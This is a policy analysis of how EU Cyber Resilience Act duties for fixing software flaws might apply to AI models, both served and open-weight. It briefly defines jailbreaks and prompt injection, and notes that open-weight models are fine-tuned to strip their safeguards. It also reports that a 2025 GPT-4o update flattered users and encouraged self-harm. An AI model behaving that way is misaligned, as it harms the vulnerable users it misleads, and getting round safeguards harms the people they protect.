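# Software vulnerability-handling duties as a model for AI safeguards after deployment

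## How software and AI models are delivered, and who can change them afterwards

A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat, such as a hacker or malware, can exploit. Software manufacturers handle vulnerabilities in products that people already use by taking in reports, confirming the flaw, writing a fix (a security update, or patch) and getting it to users. This work is becoming a legal duty in the European Union under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which requires manufacturers to keep handling vulnerabilities after they have sold a product.

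AI models are also found to have flaws after release. Developers equip them with safeguards against misuse and harm, and people keep finding ways around these. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Software makers have long experience of repairing products already in use, so their practice, and now the law that builds on it, is an obvious place to look for a template. How well it carries over to AI depends first on who holds each copy of a model and who can change that copy.

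### One vulnerability, from report to installation

WinRAR, a program for packing and unpacking compressed files, is a fairly typical case. In June 2026 Arjun Basnet of the security company Securin reported an error in the code that reads recovery volumes, which are optional files for repairing a damaged archive. When WinRAR opens the first recovery file in a set, it reserves memory for a list. Each later file contains a number that sets its entry's position in the list. The program checked that number only against a total in the same file, not against the list's actual length. An attacker who wrote both numbers could therefore make WinRAR write past the end of the list and corrupt the memory next to it, if the victim tested or repaired the attacker's files. Basnet verified that this crashes the program. He judged that an attacker could plausibly also run code on the victim's computer, but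 did not demonstrate this.

MITRE's *WinRAR / UnRAR RAR5 recovery-volume (.rev) out-of-bounds heap write* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives the dates. Securin reported the error to RARLAB, WinRAR's maker, on 3 June, and RARLAB reviewed its source code and confirmed the finding the same day. RARLAB released a fixed version, 7.23, on 30 June. Securin published the catalogue entry on 1 July, when users could already install the fix. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation at that point. RARLAB had fixed a closely related error in 2023, but only in the code for an older version of the archive format.

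The WinRAR flaw was fixed 27 days after it was reported, but users still had to install the fix themselves. Malwarebytes' *WinRAR flaw could allow attackers to take control of your computer* (2026) explains that WinRAR has no automatic updates, so people have to hear about the new version, work out which download matches their system and install it by hand. Most home users risk missing it. In July 2025, researchers at the security company ESET caught RomCom, a Russian hacking group, using a different WinRAR vulnerability for espionage. ESET's *Russian RomCom group exploits new vulnerability, targets companies in Europe and Canada* reports that the developer had a fix in a test version on the day it heard of the problem, and in a full release a few days later. Attackers count on users missing such updates, and Malwarebytes also reports that Russia-aligned groups attacked Ukrainian organisations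 through a 2025 WinRAR vulnerability long after a patch existed.

Google can send new versions of its Chrome browser to installed copies through an update channel, which WinRAR lacks. On 22 October 2026, Arni Hardarson of Neonix Security reported a weakness in Chrome's graphics code. Google paid a $4,000 reward and released the fix on 17 November, as one of 204 security fixes in its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). The interval was 26 days, almost exactly the same as WinRAR's. But Google then rolls the new version out to users over days or weeks, and it may restrict details of a flaw until most of them have the fix. It also withholds details if the flaw is in a shared component that other projects have not yet fixed.

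A distributor often stands between maker and user as well. Debian, for example, is a project that assembles free software into an operating system, including curl, a common tool for transferring data. Curl's developers had already fixed a vulnerability in the tool, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, the fix is in Debian's two development versions and the two released versions, bookworm and trixie, remain vulnerable. Debian's maintainers considered the issue minor, postponed the repair for bookworm and planned no separate security advisory for trixie. Even in ordinary software, then, the maker's control over whether users get a fix ranges from strong to rather weak.

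### Served models and downloaded models

An AI model of the kind that powers chatbots consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that the developer produces through training. Code uses these weights to turn an input into an output. Nobody can fix a model by finding a faulty check and correcting it, as a programmer could in WinRAR's source code, because what the model has learned is spread across the weights.

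Developers differ widely in how much access they give the public to model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels, from models that a company keeps entirely to itself to models that it publishes with their training data and code, without restricting their use. The most important boundary here is in the middle of that range, where the weights become available for download.

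Some AI models are served, which means that the user sends a request through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The user never has a copy of the model, so the developer keeps control of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's powers as updating filters, revoking access, monitoring patterns of use and shutting the whole system down. OpenAI used this control in 2025. After it updated its GPT-4o model in April, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version without users having to install anything.

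A provider can use the same control to remove a product that people rely on. On 12 June 2026 the White House issued a directive against foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing access for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the pause frustrated security and technology companies.

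By contrast, anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have undone that release. A hosting platform can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private computers and other sites. The developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the old one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that fixes work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. This view has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open weights itself.

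WinRAR is in a similar position, so the missing update channel is not unique to AI. The larger difference is what happens to the safeguards.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers of served models usually combine several safeguards. They train the model further, on examples and human feedback, to refuse harmful requests. They add filters, often smaller AI models, that check what the user sends and what the main model is about to return. They also write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions on how to behave that the model receives before the user's text. Their staff and software watch for patterns of abuse across accounts and ban the offenders.

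Training stores a model's refusals in its weights, so they are included whenever the weights are distributed, but they do not necessarily last. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and training on ordinary, harmless data weakened it. A business that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken its safeguards unintentionally. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the initial training data so that the model never learns it. The effect of this measure is also distributed with the weights and seems harder to reverse, but it does not help if someone later gives the model the missing information.

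Filters are separate programs that a developer can publish alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone who has the model to switch them off. Filters still prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give companies that build on the model a starting point. Similarly, the developer can recommend standing instructions, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. The developer cannot monitor or ban people who run the weights at home, because they have no account to close and the developer receives no record of what they ask.

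Attackers still get past the safeguards of served models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers and attackers keep adapting to each other. But the developer of a served model can at least change its safeguards after an attack succeeds.

### Five arrangements

A good deal of commercial AI runs on two arrangements that fall between the served model and the private download, and they make it less clear who can change a model after delivery.

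In one arrangement, a cloud company hosts the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS places each developer's models in accounts inside its own network, and the developer cannot enter those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The weights may therefore be secret even though their developer does not control the running copy. In its dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). In an earlier filing, summarised in LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), Anthropic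 said that updates need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, so either can block one. These are a litigant's statements about a military deployment, and ordinary business customers probably have looser terms.

Settings determine who can see how a hosted model is used. Under one option in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores no requests or answers and shares none with the model's developer. Under another, which certain models require, AWS may retain this data and share it with the developer. AWS had earlier guaranteed that developers never saw it. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* sharply criticizes the change, arguing that regulated companies had chosen Bedrock for that guarantee. But access to the data would help a developer notice that someone had broken a safeguard.

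In the other arrangement, an integrator, meaning a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its own product, downloads open weights. A joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. One of its case studies, Airbnb, runs its own customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American provider's infrastructure. One assistant built on them handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Bot Mutiny's account of the investigation, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), reports that Airbnb had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba repaired a flaw in Qwen, Airbnb would have to notice the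 repair, download the new weights, repeat its customisation and test the result. Airbnb's guests could do nothing about the flaw, and most would not know that the company used Qwen.

The table sets these two arrangements beside the simpler ones.

| Arrangement | Who holds the copy | Who can alter it | Who can see how people use it | Who suffers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed program with an update channel | The user | The maker, by sending updates; the user can often delay or block them | The user; the maker only as far as the program sends data back | Mainly the user, and people whose data the user keeps |
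| Served model | The developer | The developer | The developer | The user, or outsiders whom a user targets |
| Weights hosted by a cloud company | The cloud company; the developer keeps the original | The developer supplies new versions, but the cloud company, and sometimes the customer, must let them in | The customer; the cloud company and the developer under some settings | The customer, the customer's own users, or outsiders |
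| Product built on downloaded weights | The integrator, often on rented computers | The integrator | The integrator | The integrator and its customers, or outsiders |
| Private person running downloaded weights | That person | That person | That person | That person, or outsiders whom they target |

The outsiders in the last column are a serious concern. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have been further trained specifically to disable their safeguards. An individual does not need the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

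The comparison with WinRAR fits some AI flaws better than others. Someone who ignores a WinRAR update mostly endangers their own computer and data, so maker and user both want the flaw fixed, and the difficulty is getting the user to notice the update and make the effort to install it. Similarly, a prompt injection that makes an assistant leak its user's email harms the user, who would welcome a repair. But a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon harms somebody else, and the person holding the weights may prefer to keep the flawed version.

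Vulnerability handling developed for the case in the first row of the table, where a maker can learn of a flaw, change the product and send the change to a user who generally wants it. In every other row, at least one of those conditions is weaker or missing, and the condition differs from row to row. Which parts of a duty written for installed software still fit a model that is served by its developer, hosted by a cloud company, built into another company's product or run on a stranger's computer?

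## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires after a product is sold

The first recital of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two problems in the market for software and connected devices. Vulnerabilities are widespread, and manufacturers provide security updates too rarely and inconsistently. Buyers also lack the information they need to choose secure products or use them securely. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to keep engineers working on an old product it has already sold, so the law makes that work a condition of selling in the EU.

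The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of the law's Annex I. The manufacturer must also run vulnerability-handling processes that comply with Part II, and these continue after the sale. A manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The law's term for the product is "product with digital elements", which means software or hardware together with the remote processing it needs to work.

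### Timetable and amendments

The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it does not apply yet. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. It covers products regardless of when the manufacturer placed them on the EU market. The duties to handle vulnerabilities apply from 11 December 2027, and only to products that are placed on the EU market from then on or substantially modified after that date. A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with Part I or alters its intended purpose.

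No manufacturer has had to fix a flaw because of the Cyber Resilience Act so far, so there is no record of how well its vulnerability-handling duties work. The European Commission must publish its first evaluation of the Act by 11 December 2030.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and the rules on civil aviation and machinery. It did not amend the CRA, according to the regulation's full title as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus did add a provision that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the CRA. According to Digital Policy Alert, that provision applies from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, was still discussing a separate package with provisions on cybersecurity. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*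 (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for that package to create a single entry point for incident reports under the CRA and several other laws. This would simplify reporting without changing the duty to fix flaws.

Official interpretation of the Act has developed more than its text. European Commission staff answered common questions in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), and the Commission published formal guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance contains 67 practical examples and changes no obligation or date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the national market surveillance authorities, which check products and can penalise manufacturers, will probably follow the guidance.

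### The eight handling duties

Part II of Annex I has eight points. The first requires manufacturers to identify and document the vulnerabilities and components in their products, including by drawing up a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components. If someone finds a flaw in curl, for example, a manufacturer can search its lists to see which products contain it. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly, so a minimal list may not show curl if it is only included within one of those components. Manufacturers do not have to publish the list, but authorities can demand it where they need it to check compliance.

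The second and central point requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, for example through security updates. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, so that users don't have to accept new features to stay safe. The European Commission illustrates this with a smart home device that checks security certificates incorrectly. The manufacturer can repair the checking routine alone, so it should not bundle the repair with other changes. The repair is harder to separate when a PDF reader has a flaw in an outdated component. If the manufacturer has to replace the component with a stricter one, some files that used to open may no longer do so, and the law allows this combined update. Repairs to an AI model may often be more like the PDF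 reader case, since further training to fix one weakness can change how the model responds elsewhere.

Manufacturers must also test and review the security of their products regularly and effectively. Under the Commission's guidance, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises, they must check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, rather than just repeat the same tests at fixed intervals. Riskier products need more frequent testing.

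Once an update is available, the fourth point requires the manufacturer to publish information about the fixed vulnerability, including which products are affected, how severe the flaw is, what it could lead to and what users should do. In justified cases the manufacturer can wait until users have had the chance to apply the patch. Google's practice with Chrome is similar but perhaps a little more cautious, since it may restrict the details until most users have the fix, which can take longer.

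A manufacturer must also have and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which should set out how people outside the company can report a vulnerability so that the manufacturer can repair it before the details become public. The manufacturer must make it easier to share information about potential vulnerabilities, including those in other companies' components, and provide a contact address for reports. Article 13 also requires a single point of contact for users, which cannot consist only of automated tools such as a chatbot.

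The last two points concern delivery. Manufacturers need a secure way to distribute updates, so that an attacker cannot pass off malware as a patch, and it must work automatically where applicable. A consumer program that makes people find and install new versions by hand, as WinRAR does, would probably have to change. Manufacturers must also send out available security updates without delay and free of charge, with a message that explains what users may need to do. They can charge for these updates only if the product is tailor-made and the business customer has agreed. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, so a customer-management platform sold to many businesses does not count as tailor-made just because it has minor adjustments for each one. If users decline to install an update, the manufacturer is not responsible under the CRA.

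### How long support lasts

These duties last for a support period, which the manufacturer sets within limits in Article 13. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The manufacturer must consider what users reasonably expect, the product's nature and purpose, and any EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products, how long the operating environment will be available, and how long suppliers will support the core components.

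Support must last at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The recitals give the example of a contact-tracing app that people need only during a pandemic. Some subscription software also qualifies for the shorter period, such as a business antivirus program that stops working when the subscription ends. This exception could matter for served AI models, if the law covers them, because their users also have nothing left to run once access ends.

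People often keep routers, operating systems and video-editing tools for more than five years, and the recitals call for longer support for such products, so manufacturers should not treat five years as the standard term. How much longer support should last is less clear. According to the European Commission, the support period does not simply have to match the expected time of use, because the other factors also count, and this gives a company some room to argue for a shorter period.

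Several provisions limit that discretion. The manufacturer must record the information it used to set the support period, and authorities can ask to see it. A joint group of national authorities is to publish average support periods by product category. If the data suggest that support periods in a category are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for it. Buyers must also be able to see, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends, which should help with the lack of information described in the first recital.

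The support period starts when the manufacturer places the product on the market, not when a customer buys it. For hardware, this applies to each unit. The European Commission gives the example of a manufacturer that places 10,000 identical devices on the market in January 2028 with support until January 2033. If the manufacturer places another 5,000 on the market in January 2030, it must set a separate support period for those. A distributor may keep selling leftover devices after their support has ended, so two customers could buy identical devices on the same day and receive very different amounts of support.

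Software has caused more confusion. Tsai's post *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) quotes the app developer Ron Elemans, who complained that the five years start again every time someone buys a particular version of an app. If so, a small developer could never stop supporting a version that was still on sale. But the Commission's guidance, published a month before the post, does not support this reading. As Orrick explains, a developer places a version of its software on the market once, when it first supplies it, and further downloads of that version do not count as new placements. A substantial modification does count as a new placement, but it only requires the developer to reassess the support period and does not automatically restart it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that every bug fix could trigger another five years, and it reports that the final guidance settled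 this point too. Under this reading, however, someone who downloads an app late in its support period may get only a few months of guaranteed fixes.

### Old versions and old updates

Article 13 lets a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions of its software fix vulnerabilities only in the latest one. Users of earlier versions must be able to get the latest version free of charge, without spending money to adapt the hardware or software they run it on. An operating system upgrade can meet this condition if it runs on the computers people already have, but not if they must buy a faster processor or more memory. If an older smartphone cannot run the newest operating system, the manufacturer must keep providing security updates for the latest version the phone can run. The manufacturer's other vulnerability-handling duties, such as having a disclosure policy, still apply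 to all versions.

The same rule would only partly fit the habits of open-weight AI developers. A developer that publishes an improved model for free could leave the earlier one unrepaired. But the new model is sometimes larger and needs more memory, and users whose computers could not run it would be entitled to a repair of the model they already had.

Manufacturers may keep public archives of old software if they clearly warn users about the risks of running unsupported versions. But they must keep each security update they issue during the support period available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. People who reinstall an old product can then at least bring it up to its last supported state.

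When support ends, the manufacturer must show users a notice on the product if this is technically feasible. The recitals suggest that it consider releasing the source code to the public or to another company that commits to handling vulnerabilities, but this is voluntary. A manufacturer that goes out of business must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Article 13 does not oblige anyone else to take over the repairs.

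### A camera with five years' support

Suppose that a manufacturer places a home security camera on the EU market in February 2028 and sets a support period of five years.

| Date | What happens | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | The camera goes on the market | Handle vulnerabilities from now on, and make sure that buyers can see the end date, February 2033 |
| November 2032 | The manufacturer fixes a flaw | Send out the update free of charge and publish information about the flaw |
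| February 2033 | Support ends | Notify users through the product, if technically feasible |
| April 2033 | A researcher finds another flaw | Nothing under the handling duties |
| February 2038 | Ten years have passed since the camera went on the market | Keep the instructions and technical documentation available until this date |
| November 2042 | Ten years have passed since the update | Keep the update available until this date |

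The November 2032 update stays available for almost a decade after the support period ends. Someone who finds the camera in a drawer in 2040 can still install that update, but the flaw discovered in April 2033 will remain unless the manufacturer chose to fix it. Even if the two flaws are equally dangerous, the manufacturer is required to fix only the earlier one, because the later one came to light after the support period ended.

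The manufacturer may still have to report the April 2033 flaw. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the reporting duties continue after support ends. If the manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw, it must notify the authorities and the affected users, even though it does not have to provide a patch.

The result also depends on when the manufacturer placed each camera on the market. If it placed a second batch of the same model on the market in January 2030, support for those cameras would normally run until at least January 2035, and the manufacturer would have to deal with the April 2033 flaw in them. Any patch would presumably also work on the 2028 cameras, but Article 13 does not seem to entitle their owners to it.

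An authority could also question the five-year support period. If people typically use such cameras for eight years, the manufacturer would have to justify a shorter period by the other factors in Article 13, and meeting the five-year minimum would not be enough.

### Recalls, inspections and fines

Sometimes a manufacturer cannot fix a serious flaw, particularly in hardware. If it knows or has reason to believe that a product or its own processes do not comply with the CRA, it must immediately correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the product, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps further units from reaching customers, while a recall also aims to retrieve units already sold to them. The European Commission expects withdrawals and recalls only in exceptional cases, where a flaw creates a very significant risk and no adequate mitigation exists. Market surveillance authorities would probably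 become involved in those cases.

For ordinary products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, including its vulnerability-handling processes, and declares the result. Some products that the law classes as important, such as home security cameras, face more scrutiny. Camera manufacturers can rely on self-assessment only if they apply a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has recognised for this purpose. Otherwise they need an independent assessor. Under one available procedure, the assessor examines the camera's design and then periodically audits how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not formally recognised any harmonised standard for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

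Member states set the detailed rules on penalties. Fines for breaching Annex I or the duties in Article 13 can reach €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €250 million. Misleading an authority that has requested information can bring a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how large the company is and whether it has already been fined for something similar. Consumers can also bring collective actions under a separate directive. The article on fines applies only from December 2027.

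### How soon is "without delay"?

None of these penalties applies merely because a product has a flaw. The product must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker could use under practical conditions, when the manufacturer places it on the market. Afterwards the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities effectively, but the European Commission says this does not require a patch for every flaw. The manufacturer must determine whether a vulnerability matters for its product, assess the risk and choose a remedy to match. The remedy could be a patch, advice on a workaround, a change to the user manual or instructions for switching off the affected feature.

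The Commission gives three examples. In the first, attackers can run their own code on a smart home hub over the internet and take control of other devices connected to it. The manufacturer may have to issue an immediate patch and guidance for users. In the second, a Wi-Fi router contains a library with a memory error, but the router's software never calls the faulty functions. The manufacturer may document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release. In the third, an office printer has an open debugging interface, which an attacker could reach only by breaking a seal, taking the printer apart and soldering wires to its circuit board. Documentation and some advice to users may be enough.

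One criticism of the CRA is that "without delay" is too vague for a manufacturer to know when it has broken the law. The CRA gives manufacturers 24 hours to send their first warning about an exploited vulnerability, but it sets no number of days for the repair itself. The Commission's examples help with the order of priorities but are all fairly easy cases. The WinRAR flaw from June 2026 is more typical of what authorities would have to judge, since it was plausibly dangerous but had no known victims. Neither the text nor the examples settle whether the 27 days RARLAB took to fix it would be acceptable.

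A single deadline would work poorly because the law covers products as different as web browsers, toys and industrial control systems. A deadline that is reasonable for a browser might force the maker of a control system to release an update before testing it properly, while one long enough for the control system would give the browser's maker an excuse to wait. A standard based on risk avoids both problems, but it relies on the manufacturer's own assessment, and a manufacturer saves money by rating a risk as low.

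The guidance offers some protection against this. Orrick reports that manufacturers must measure risk against the level of security the law requires, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. They must also document the vulnerabilities they learn of and keep the risk assessment up to date, so an authority can later examine why a repair took as long as it did. This makes the duty enforceable in clear cases, such as when a manufacturer ignores a dangerous flaw for months. In less clear cases the criticism is largely justified, and manufacturers will have to wait for standards, further guidance or court decisions to learn how much time they have.

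The flexible standard may be more useful for AI safeguards than a strict one. Developers cannot promise to eliminate jailbreaks, so they could not obey a law that demanded a complete repair for each one. Under a duty modelled on Part II, a developer could respond to a serious jailbreak with a new filter, a restriction on a risky feature or further training, and would have to show that the response matched the danger. But a developer could also issue little more than a warning and claim that the risk was low. An authority would need enough expertise to contradict that claim, and methods of measuring such risks are much less settled for AI models than for routers and printers.

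## Which products and suppliers the duty covers

The duty to handle vulnerabilities falls on the manufacturer of a product with digital elements, but only if it supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. How this applies is clear for a security camera but less clear for an AI model, which the same company may offer on a website, put in a phone app, sell inside an appliance and give away as a file.

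The CRA's full text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also covers only products whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. An indirect connection is enough, so a model that only works inside a larger connected program qualifies. The regulation excludes some sectors. For example, AI software that counts as a medical device follows the medical device rules instead.

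The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252, discusses scope at length. Orrick describes it as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* reports that formal adoption must wait for the translations. Either way, the wording should be final.

### Software that runs on the user's side

Under the guidance, software is a product if the user downloads, installs or otherwise obtains it and can then run it on their own systems. Orrick explains that software the supplier runs remotely for users to access is normally outside the CRA. A browser extension is therefore a product, but a web application used only through a browser generally is not. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), referred to making software available "for download or remote access",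 which could have suggested a wider scope.

A chatbot website is outside the CRA under this test because its users never receive a copy of the model. The CRA therefore does not require the developer to fix even serious flaws in the chatbot, publish information about them or provide an address for reporting them.

Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers many cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. It requires cloud providers that are at least medium-sized to manage security risks to their networks and services. This duty concerns how an organisation protects itself, so it overlaps only partly with a duty to repair a product. For example, a provider could secure its servers well and still offer a chatbot that anyone can persuade to give dangerous instructions.

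This test does not depend on whether the weights are secret. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, which installs it on its own servers. The model and the code that runs it probably count as a product because the bank operates them, even though the public cannot download them. If the bank instead uses the same model through Amazon's Bedrock, it is using a cloud service.

### Remote processing that a product needs

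A served model can still come under the CRA as part of a product, because the law treats a product and its "remote data processing" as one. The guidance's test for such processing, as set out on cyberresilienceact.eu, has three conditions. The processing must take place at a distance from the product, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the processing software or had this done under its responsibility.

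A phone app that sends questions to its manufacturer's own served model meets all of these conditions. The app runs on the user's phone, so it is a product, and it cannot answer anything without the model. The CRA's recitals describe almost the same case, a mobile app that needs a programming interface or database from a service its manufacturer developed. The manufacturer must therefore handle vulnerabilities in both the app and the model throughout the support period.

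Software on the manufacturer's server counts as part of the product even if only one function depends on it. If a photo editor works offline except for a feature that removes objects using the maker's served model, that model is part of the product. The manufacturer's internal systems are not, and Orrick gives personnel systems and the infrastructure for distributing security updates as examples. The computers on which a developer trains its models are probably excluded for the same reason, although any flaw that training leaves in the model would still be in the product.

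The last condition excludes a lot of commercial AI. Many companies sell apps that rely on a model that another company develops and serves. The recitals exclude cloud services that are designed and developed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer, so the app is covered but the model behind it is not. The app's manufacturer still has to assess the risks of its own product. It could limit what the app does with the model's answers, for example by asking the user before it sends an email. But it cannot repair the model, and the CRA does not require the model's developer to do so for someone else's app.

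The CRA requires a developer that offers a model in its own app to handle the model's vulnerabilities. If the developer also offers the model on a website, people who use the website benefit from the same repairs. A competitor that offers only a website has no such duty, even if its model is identical and has more users.

### Commercial supply and open-source software

A supplier can act commercially without charging for its software. The recitals list other signs of commercial activity, including using the software as a platform to earn money from other services, charging more for technical support than it costs, and requiring users' personal data for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chatbot app that makes users hand over personal data to train future models would probably be commercial for that reason alone. Manufacturers may release unfinished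 software for testing, such as a model labelled a "preview", but only for as long as the testing takes, and they must follow the vulnerability-handling rules as far as possible in the meantime.

Free and open-source software has lighter rules, because much of it comes from volunteers and foundations that lack the resources to meet a manufacturer's duties. To qualify, software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared* says lawmakers deliberately went beyond the organisation's definition of open source by adding "openly shared". According to Orrick, under the guidance, "openly shared" means that the code is publicly available, not just provided to paying customers.

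Open-source software is on the market only if its supplier charges for it or otherwise monetises it, in which case the supplier has all the duties of a manufacturer. Orrick reports that a free "community version" that is not monetised is not on the market, even if its code is almost the same as a paid edition's. Charging separately for support or training does not by itself make the free software commercial.

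Companies and foundations that give software away may still be "open-source software stewards", which are organisations that systematically support the development of particular open-source software intended for commercial activities and ensure that it remains viable. A company that offers both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one. A private individual who offers a free version has no duties under the CRA.

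Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with the authorities and report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. They do not have to repair anything themselves, and the European Commission confirms that they cannot be fined for breaking these rules. Their duties are much weaker than a manufacturer's, but they at least give authorities an organisation to contact.

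The website that hosts the files usually has no duties because, under the recitals, hosting products on an open repository does not by itself put them on the market. Hugging Face, for example, would count as a distributor only if it supplied models in the course of a commercial activity.

### Are weights software?

All of these rules are about software, which the CRA defines as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". A weights file consists of numbers, so the definition may not cover it.

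One reading is that weights are data. The draft guidance says that computer code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which is written in a programming language and then compiled or interpreted. The final guidance also mentions both, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Weights fit neither description, because a separate program reads them and uses them in its calculations, much as a navigation app reads a map. The recitals also refer to "software and data" when discussing the benefits of open sharing, which suggests that lawmakers distinguished the two, yet the definition of open source mentions only software.

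The other reading is that weights are software because they determine what the system does. New weights can make a harmless chatbot dangerous without any change to the surrounding code, whereas a new map doesn't change how a navigation app works. The CRA is also meant to be technology-neutral, which would be undermined by a definition that excluded the most important part of an AI system. The recitals also name data poisoning as an AI-specific vulnerability. This is an attack that plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and the resulting damage is in the weights.

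The first reading fits the wording better. The recital on data poisoning gives the second reading less support than it seems to, because it is about high-risk AI products, which contain code as well as weights. A manufacturer can be responsible for the weights in its product even if not every weights file is itself a product. But developers often publish weights together with code for running them, and a court could well treat such a package as software. The second reading is therefore more plausible for a typical download than for a file containing only weights.

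The Commission does not appear to have ruled on this. Neither Orrick's nor cyberresilienceact.eu's account of the final guidance mentions a decision on weights. Orrick notes that later Commission guidance may address how the CRA relates to the AI Act.

### Are open weights open source?

Even if weights are software, publishing them may not count as sharing their source code. The argument for calling open weights open source is that people adapt a model by changing its weights, just as programmers adapt a program by changing its source code. But the developer produced the weights from training code and data, and often keeps both secret. Someone who has only the weights can alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check how it was made. The draft guidance describes source code as instructions written in a programming language, which fits the training code much better than the weights.

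A licence that forbids certain uses or excludes large companies also falls outside the CRA's definition of free and open-source software, because it does not give everyone the required rights. The AI Act has separate rules for open models. inno3's *Open source and AI* explains that those rules depend mainly on the licence and on publication, while the CRA's rules depend on commercial activity, so a release that gets lighter treatment under one law may not get it under the other.

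The table shows what follows for a developer that puts weights on a public repository.

| Legal status of the weights | How the developer releases them | The developer's duties under the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Not software | In any way | None for the weights alone |
| Open-source software | Free, without monetising them | None, or a steward's duties if an organisation supports them systematically |
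| Open-source software | For a price, or monetised in another way | All the duties of a manufacturer |
| Software, but not open source | In the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge | All the duties of a manufacturer |

As the last row shows, a free download can still create duties. The CRA covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and its special treatment of free releases applies only to open-source software. Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles* notes that the July guidance distinguishes software that is free of charge from software that is open source. A developer that keeps its training code secret or restricts its licence could therefore have more duties than one that shares everything.

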